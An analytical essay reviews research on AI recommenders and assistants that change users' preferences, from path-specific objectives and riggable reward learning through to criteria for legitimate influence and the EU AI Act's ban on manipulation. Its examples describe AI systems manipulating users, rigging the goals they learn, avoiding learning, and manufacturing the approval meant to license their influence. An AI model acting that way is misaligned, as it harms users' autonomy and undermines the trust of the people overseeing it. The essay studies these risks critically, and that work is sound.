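Derek's assistant gains nothing from his unhappiness but causes it anyway. Several designs remove a system's incentive to change people's preferences (a control incentive) by cutting the causal path through those preferences that the incentive requires. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that intention, as it defines the term, requires a similar path. A system can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its reward. Cutting the path therefore removes both the incentive and the intention, but the system can still change people's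 preferences as a side effect.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a simple design that Everitt and others had proposed a year earlier. Developers train a model of a user's preferences and then freeze it. They reward the recommender for the clicks the frozen model predicts rather than the clicks the user actually makes. The recommender can still change the user's opinions, but this doesn't affect its reward.

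In the music example, suppose a concert costs the service 5 and the frozen model keeps the user's rating of playlists at 4. Persuading the user to rate playlists higher would cost 3 and earn nothing extra, because the frozen model doesn't include the higher rating, so earnings from playlists would fall from 30 to 27. The service therefore puts on concerts, which earn 50. If a concert costs 8, the service doesn't persuade the user but still supplies playlists, so the shortfall remains.

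Suppose people grow fonder of whatever they hear often. A user who gets playlists because concerts are expensive may come to love playlists. The user's tastes have then changed, even though the service didn't aim for this and gains nothing from it.

Predicting behaviour matters because fixing the scores alone can still give a system reason to influence people's tastes. The robot in the cooking game uses the player's original scores, but its reward also depends on which jobs the player does. Those depend on the player's current tastes, so the robot gains by keeping those tastes as they were. A recommender rewarded for predicted clicks has no such reason to stop users' tastes from changing, though it will keep recommending content that suits their old opinions after those opinions change.

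### Ignoring effects that run through preferences

Farquhar and colleagues generalise this design. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs might be. Their method has four steps:

1. Developers decide which parts of the world are delicate.
2. They choose a default action and estimate how the delicate parts would develop after it.
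3. They score each possible action by the reward it would earn if it had its usual effects on everything else, but the delicate parts developed as they would after the default.
4. They train the system to maximise that score.

An ordinary system maximises *U(a, Z(a))*, where *Z(a)* is how the person's preferences develop after action *a*. A system with a path-specific objective maximises *U(a, Z(ā))*, where *ā* is the default action. The choice of *a* doesn't affect *Z(ā)*, so the system has no control incentive over preferences. It can still earn reward in other ways, for example by serving users so well that they come back more often.

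The paper illustrates this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. Going the long way round earns 1. A shorter path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot could push them into the river. An ordinary robot pushes them in. A robot that treats the person's position as delicate calculates as if they will stay on the path whatever it does, so it goes the long way round.

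The second robot doesn't always take the long way. If it makes a random move that accidentally knocks the person into the river, it then takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, but it is more troubling in a recommender that can change people's opinions. If the recommender radicalised someone by accident, it would have no incentive to undo the damage and could keep serving the extreme videos that person now clicks on.

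They also tested the method on the simulated news site built by Krueger and colleagues, where users grow more interested in the topics they see. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the site. In one version, they estimated how interests would develop under random recommendations. In another, they assumed each user's interest in their favourite topic would grow slightly at every step, and in a third they held interests at their starting values. All three versions slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Krueger's remedy of moving recommenders between groups of users slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

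None of the versions stopped the drift, because in this simulation even random recommendations change users' interests. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate part of the world is "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Their comparison is a puzzle box, which comes apart easily under the right pressure but survives fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. They also admit that the content someone finds most interesting may happen to be what would radicalise them, in which case a recommender could do so just by serving their existing interests well.

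Derek's case is unstable in this sense. If his preferences are the delicate part, the assistant calculates as if he will keep wanting to be a poet, so it encourages him.

The score also can't be measured directly by experiment beyond a single step, because no real user can both receive a year of playlists and keep the tastes they would have had without them. Developers need a simulation or further assumptions to estimate it.

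### Learning a goal without steering it

Some systems learn their goals while they are already acting, and may influence what they learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares such a system to a child who will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. Suppose a banker's career is worth 10 by a banker's standards and a doctor's career is worth 1 by a doctor's. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child asks the mother. The child is then choosing a goal instead of learning one, and the paper calls this process "riggable". The child would ask her even if doing so carried a penalty of 1. The penalty makes the result worse by either career's standards, but the banker's career would still score 9, compared with 1 for the doctor's.

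A system may also avoid learning. In one of their experiments, an agent on a small grid could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each move reduced its reward by 0.1. Both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent never asked them. Until it asked, its reward was an equal mixture of the banker's and the doctor's, so it took the money for a nominal 4.9. By the doctor's standards, it earned −0.1. An assistant that expected Alice to ask for vegetables might have a similar reason not to consult her.

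A system can still have an incentive to change its goal even if it can't make any one goal more likely. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Beforehand, the agent can swap the two goals, so that it aims for a black win when it plays white and a white win when it plays black. Each goal remains equally likely, but the agent will swap them because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

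Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stronger condition. A learning process is "uninfluenceable" if the agent's experience matters only as evidence about the world it is in:

*P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)*

Here *h* is everything the agent has done and seen, *R* is a possible reward function, and the sum runs over the possible worlds μ. The agent can act to find out which world it is in, but it can't change which reward function goes with that world. If both parents are sure to agree, asking either of them is this kind of learning.

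Developers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened under a fixed policy. If they tell an agent to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour, the agent could write the reward itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. A music service built this way would try to earn the rating its user would have given if the service had never existed, and would use the user's real ratings only as evidence of that hypothetical rating. The service would gain nothing by making the user easier to please, though its recommendations could still change the user's tastes by accident.

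This protection makes the system harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so developers have to settle a great deal in advance. The system may then treat a user's sincere change of mind as irrelevant.

Some preferences may also not exist yet when a system tries to learn them. One commenter on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, a forum post describing a version of the idea, argued that preferences about the distant future mostly don't exist in enough detail when learning begins, and that people form them by reflecting. Another replied that such values must already be implicit in how a person's brain works, since otherwise the person would have no reason to care what their reflection produced. The problem seems smaller for everyday tastes, but someone who has never heard live music may have no settled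 view of concerts for a service to discover.

The evidence for these designs comes from small examples and simulations. Carroll and colleagues analyse imaginary people with a few possible states, Farquhar and colleagues simulate news readers, and Armstrong and colleagues use a grid of twelve squares. None of these papers tests its proposals on a language model or a recommender with real users. The designs would be hard to apply to a chatbot, because its developers would have to predict what a user's original self would have thought of a conversation that self never had.

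### How people would have changed anyway

Natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward, ParetoUD, path-specific objectives and counterfactual learning all require an account of what would have happened without the system. Freezing a user's preferences avoids this requirement only by assuming that the preferences would have stayed the same. Farquhar and colleagues recommend freezing them only where developers expect little change.

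Social media researchers have compared recommenders with several baselines, including reverse-chronological posts, random recommendations, a different recommender and no platform at all. The choice of baseline can reverse the results. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because they expect a site that ranks articles by readers' votes to show it by default. If the default were clickbait every day, ParetoUD would allow only clickbait, because the trusting reader scores ten days of it at 50 and any other plan lower, and would therefore veto any ordinary news. Under constrained real-time reward, the system would have to make the reader distrustful on the first day, because the default does, but could then show news.

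A company could estimate a baseline by withholding its recommender from a random group of users and watching how their tastes develop. This would give only an average for the group, and friends who still use the recommender could influence the group's tastes. The baseline is harder to define for a chatbot, since someone without it might ask a friend, search the web or use a rival chatbot.

Even a perfect estimate of how people would have changed wouldn't establish whether the change would have been good for them. Diana, for example, would stay on the couch if left alone.

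The baseline must also be independent of what the system does, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, or the incentive returns. This makes lock-in hard to avoid. Suppose the music service updates its user's ratings only every ten periods, and a concert costs 5. If it never persuades the user, it earns 50 in each block of ten periods, or 100 over two. If it persuades the user during the first block, it still supplies concerts in that block and earns 47. At the update, the rating for playlists rises from 4 to 9, and playlists earn 80 in the second block, for a total of 127. A service that counts only ten periods leaves the user's tastes alone, but one that counts twenty earns more by changing them before the next update. The developers could update the ratings only for changes that would have happened without the service, but they would need to know what those changes were.

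## Criteria for legitimate influence on what people want

Even if developers knew exactly which changes in a user's tastes their system had caused, they would still have to decide which of those changes were acceptable. They can't decide that from the scores, because Bob and Diana have identical scores, yet many people would shield Bob from conspiracy theories and nudge Diana to exercise.

One could reply that the cases look identical only because the model leaves out whatever makes them different. Carroll and colleagues partly agree, but they doubt anyone could collect all the relevant information. A social media company would need it for every hobby, holiday destination and political party its users might come to like. They also admit that Diana's case is debatable, since she doesn't want the nudges and may have the right to stay on the couch.

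The DR-MDP's most obvious omission is what people think about changes to their own preferences. Bob can score conspiracy theories, but he can't separately score his own conversion. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a richer model could let him, but over enough days, other scores would still outweigh that one. His objection is sure to protect him only if it works as a veto, and then someone has to decide which objections get that power.

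### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentive (whether training rewards the influence), intent (whether the system plans for it), harm, and covertness (how unaware people are of the way the system is changing them).

Incentives help predict manipulation but don't define it, because a chatbot trained on manipulative people's messages may manipulate people even if nobody rewards it for that. Researchers could test for intent by changing how a system's actions affect people and watching whether it adapts. If the music service's advertisements stopped working and it found another way to raise the rating for playlists, then another when that failed too, the effect would probably not be an accident.

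Covertness is hard to measure. People may be mistaken about how an app works, and asking whether it changed them encourages them to say yes. Researchers could instead measure how well users understand the app, but even its designers may not understand it well.

Under one definition the paper discusses, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires a baseline and a theory of well-being, so people who disagree about whether Arneson should take his pill will also disagree about harm. Influence can do good even when it bypasses people's judgment. When a government registers everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out, many more people end up registered, partly because opting out takes effort. Carroll, Chan and colleagues don't combine the axes into a definition because researchers disagree about which axes are essential.

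### Preferences about preferences

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible changes in preference from manipulation. They argue that the distinction has to take account of the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how they may change. For example, someone might be glad to learn to love opera by going with a friend, but not by hypnosis.

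They use Colburn's test for covert influence to classify learning and character planning as permissible and induced addiction as impermissible. They also favour influence that serves people's interests and helps them towards their own goals. Read strictly, the criterion about goals would count against a teacher who gives a pupil a new goal.

Philosophers often try to settle such matters by asking what a person would want after calm, informed reflection. Franklin and colleagues point out that trusting calm reflection is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge when they are emotional. They also don't think a meta-preference should always take priority, since a weak wish to like something less shouldn't automatically override a strong liking for it.

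*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that recommenders need to take account of what users want their preferences to be. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, and would presumably welcome a recommender that caused this change. A system that penalises all unnatural shifts in preference can't distinguish this change from an unwelcome one. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender that could predict how an item would change a user's preferences should ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers what a film contains. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, so that someone who had watched two musicals from the 1970s could explain that they hadn't developed a passion for them.

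Getting meaningful consent to changes in what people want requires better predictions about real users than anyone can yet make. Asking about one item at a time could also miss slow changes. The avid listener who accepted seven small offers in a row ended up with a mix of concerts and playlists they would have refused at the start. A service that wanted meaningful consent would have to ask about the overall result as well as each change.

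### Control over the change

Ammann (2023), in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that AI systems can go wrong both by changing people's values illegitimately and by preventing legitimate changes. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how the change happens, and especially on whether the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it. Suppose three people come to love jazz. The first suspected it was worth learning to appreciate and spent weeks going to concerts. The second joined a cult that used drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. The third used a video site whose recommender kept playing jazz. The first change seems legitimate and the second does not, though both people end up loving jazz. The third is unclear, because the viewer could have stopped watching but never set out to change.

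People can also sensibly agree to a change they won't be able to interrupt, as when someone joins a long sea voyage knowing it will change them. Ammann accepts that insisting on control would rule out some good changes, but thinks giving it up would be more dangerous.

Kanwal and Tran treat influence as unavoidable and try to set limits on it. They think ParetoUD, which requires every possible version of a person to approve, would too often recommend doing nothing. In *Constructive Alignment*, a system pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five conditions:

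| Condition | What it limits | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values | Σ γᵗ C(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε₁ |
| Reflective endorsement | The person's dissatisfaction on looking back | R(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε₂ |
| Bounded influence | Distance from how preferences would have developed under a baseline | Σ Δₜ ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences | Expected error at t + 1 ≤ error at t |
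| Empowerment | Loss of future options while the system is unsure what the person wants | None given |

*C* measures conflict in situation *sₜ*, and γ can give later conflict less weight. *R* measures how much the person, given their final preferences, would rather have had a history other than τ. Δₜ is the distance at step *t* between the person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline. The other symbols are limits that someone has to choose.

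The formulas for bounded influence need revision. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change, but Δₜ is the total distance from the baseline, so a rating could reach the limit in a single step. The budget *B* adds up that distance over every step, which penalises lasting changes. If *B* is 100, a craze that raises a rating by 10 for nine periods is within budget, but a love of mathematics that permanently raises a rating by 3 exceeds it in the 34th period. Because the formula compares expected preferences, a system that is equally likely to raise a rating from 5 to 9 or lower it to 1 would appear to have no influence at all.

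Kanwal and Tran offer the formulas as a sketch, and these faults are fixable. Choosing the baseline is harder. They suggest that a human tutor may be the right baseline for an educational system, and concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. They also call their conditions "meta-preferences", but these conditions come from designers, whereas Franklin and colleagues use the term for the views of the person who will change.

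### Five cases

These criteria often agree, but not always for the same reasons. Consider five systems:

- A music feed that earns reward for plays narrows a listener's taste from a dozen genres to one. The listener enjoys the result and hasn't noticed the change.
- A student uses a mathematics tutor to pass an exam, and its puzzles are so good that she comes to love the subject.
- A lonely man talks every night to a companion chatbot, which is always patient. He gradually expects less of his friends and stops calling them. The chatbot's maker earns more the longer he talks.
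- Alice's health assistant soothes her out of her diet.
- A manager who hardly sees his children asks an assistant to help him care less about promotion. It does so openly, and its maker gains nothing.

The table adds Colburn's test of whether the influence works only while it stays hidden, and the part of Khader's test that covers whether the new preference is compatible with basic flourishing.

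| Criterion | Music feed | Tutor | Companion | Alice's assistant | Less ambition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four axes | Unclear | Acceptable | Objectionable | Objectionable | Acceptable |
| The user's earlier meta-preferences | Unclear | Probably acceptable | Probably objectionable | Objectionable | Acceptable |
| Control over the change (Ammann) | Unclear | Acceptable | Unclear | Objectionable | Acceptable |
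| Five conditions (Kanwal and Tran) | Depends on the baseline | Depends on the baseline | Probably objectionable | Objectionable | Depends on the limits |
| Hidden influence (Colburn) | Probably acceptable | Acceptable | Unclear | Unclear | Acceptable |
| Basic flourishing (Khader) | Acceptable | Acceptable | Objectionable | Objectionable | Acceptable |

Nearly everyone would approve of the tutor, but the criteria about process don't fully explain why. If the tutor had used the same methods to teach the student to love a puzzle game that the tutor's maker sells for £30 a month, she would have been just as aware of what was happening and just as free to stop, but many people would approve less. We approve of the tutor partly because we think mathematics is worth loving. But if the tutor had taught her to love mathematics by making her ashamed of everything else she enjoyed, we would object,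 even though the result was the same. A plausible standard therefore has to include criteria for both the process and the content of the desire.

The criteria lead to different conclusions about the music feed because so little is at stake. A narrow taste in music doesn't threaten anyone's flourishing, so a content test gives no reason to object to it. Whether the feed has gone too far depends on whether we compare the listener with someone who gets random songs or with someone who listens to what their friends play. The simplest way to settle the question would have been to ask the listener, before the feed had much effect, whether they minded losing the other eleven genres.

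The man with the companion chatbot can stop at any time, but there is no particular moment when he has to decide whether to. If his friends treated him badly, expecting less of them might even be reasonable. The case against the chatbot is much stronger if he once wanted close friends and his friends would still have welcomed a call.

Alice's case shows why Kanwal and Tran need more than one condition. She is content at the end, so reflective endorsement counts in the assistant's favour. The assistant violates epistemic integrity if its soothing left her with false beliefs about her health. But if she knew all the risks and had stopped caring, the only objections would be the limit on how far the assistant may change her and her own earlier instruction.

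That same limit is too strict for the manager. If he asks the assistant to lower his rating of promotion from 9 to 3 and the designers have set δ at 2, the assistant has to refuse most of the change. A request should surely raise the limit, but the assistant should first find out whether he wants a different life or is just exhausted after a bad month.

### When the system produces the approval

A capable system might be able to produce the approval that is supposed to make its influence legitimate. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender that respects its users' meta-preferences could try to change those too, and that nobody knows how easy this would be. In the music example with a concert cost of 5, the service earns 77 if it persuades the user and 50 if it doesn't. If a regulator required it to get the user's permission first, the service would gain by spending anything up to 27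 on making the user willing to give it.

Adding another layer of preferences doesn't solve this, because if the user had rules about how their meta-preferences may change, the service could influence those rules too. Each layer may still make persuasion harder. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, since the sight of a burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. A system may also be able to change a person's fundamental values without their agreement, even if, as one could argue, everyone has some they would never agree to change.

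Relying on later regret to identify illegitimate influence has a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues used an AI model to grade Claude conversations and told it to look for users who felt "talked into" a moral position and blamed the chatbot for it. A user who has been completely converted may feel no such regret, so by that standard the change could pass for legitimate growth.

The objection can rule out too much, though. If approval counted only when nobody had influenced it, no approval would count, because everyone's views about influence come partly from other people. Parents, for example, raise children who grow up to approve of their upbringing. The music service's case is suspicious because the same company shapes the user's approval, uses it as a defence and makes money from it.

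### Keeping approval independent

A company could ask for consent before its system can influence the answer. Alice gave her instruction at the right time, and an assistant that treated it as binding would have kept her on her diet. The drawback is that this locks people into their earlier answer, and people asked about a change they have never experienced may not know what they are refusing. Consent could expire after a year, but the system would then have a year to influence whether people renew it. Alice might do better to name a friend who has to agree before the assistant drops her instruction.

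The friend would be an independent judge, as the wife was for Parfit's Russian socialist. Professional auditors could do the same for thousands of users, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues recommend both auditing and more democratic control of AI systems. Judges are most useful when they have a fact to check, such as Alice's blood pressure. They are less useful for matters of taste, and Barnes's work on disability suggests that outsiders can mistake an unfamiliar life for a bad one. Independent judges may also become hard to find if most people talk to the same few chatbots.

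Another safeguard is to make changes easy to reverse. The music feed could offer a month of varied music every year, and the companion could pause for a few weeks, to give people a chance to notice what had changed. This helps only if they still have some wish to go back. An irreversible change can also be good, like the student's love of mathematics, which may last all her life. Reversibility seems most valuable for changes that nobody asked for.

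These safeguards all depend on someone's judgment. A different approach separates whoever shapes a want from whoever profits by meeting it. An independent adviser who recommended music for a flat fee, with no share in the sales, would gain nothing by making the user fonder of playlists. Many countries limit doctors' right to sell the drugs they prescribe for a similar reason. The separation also has to exclude commissions from suppliers and pay based on users' ratings, since an adviser paid by ratings still gains by making users easier to please.

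For recommenders and shopping assistants, this is probably the best of the four safeguards, because it reduces the motive for influence and doesn't rely on preferences that the system can change. But it would forbid some good arrangements, such as a tutor who inspires a love of mathematics and then sells more lessons. It is also hard to apply to a companion chatbot, which creates a want for its company and meets it in the same conversation, so prior consent and an outside judge may have to suffice in that case.

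### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the ban applies to an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The system must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and causing them to make one they wouldn't otherwise have made. Significant harm must also be reasonably likely. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* describes a related ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

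The draft of the EU AI Act that Franklin and colleagues quoted in 2022 covered subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. The final text adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that wasn't the aim. This matters for systems that learn to influence people without anyone planning it, though companies may still argue that the word "purposefully" excludes such systems.

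The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities must assess each case individually, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission published non-binding guidelines two days later, but the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the law. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives those figures for Article 5's newest ban, on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December.

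The ban on manipulation mostly does not cover slow changes in preference. The Act's preamble includes harms that accumulate over time, but the ban concerns informed decisions, and a person whose tastes have changed can still make them. The music service's user knows what a playlist is and chooses it. To bring a case, a regulator would have to show that the service impaired the user's judgment earlier, while it was changing those tastes. A narrower taste in music is also unlikely to count as significant harm, though this is a smaller obstacle. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, under the guidelines, advertising personalised to people's preferences is "not inherently manipulative", provided that it avoids the prohibited techniques.

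Alice would have a better case, especially if her assistant gave her false reassurance and her health suffered. If everything it told her was true, her lawyers would have to argue that soothing her was manipulative. The companion's user might have a case if he were fourteen, because of the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. In either case, the regulator would have to establish what the person would have decided without the system, the same baseline problem developers face. Evidence of what users wanted before using it would help, and the company may be the only one that has any.
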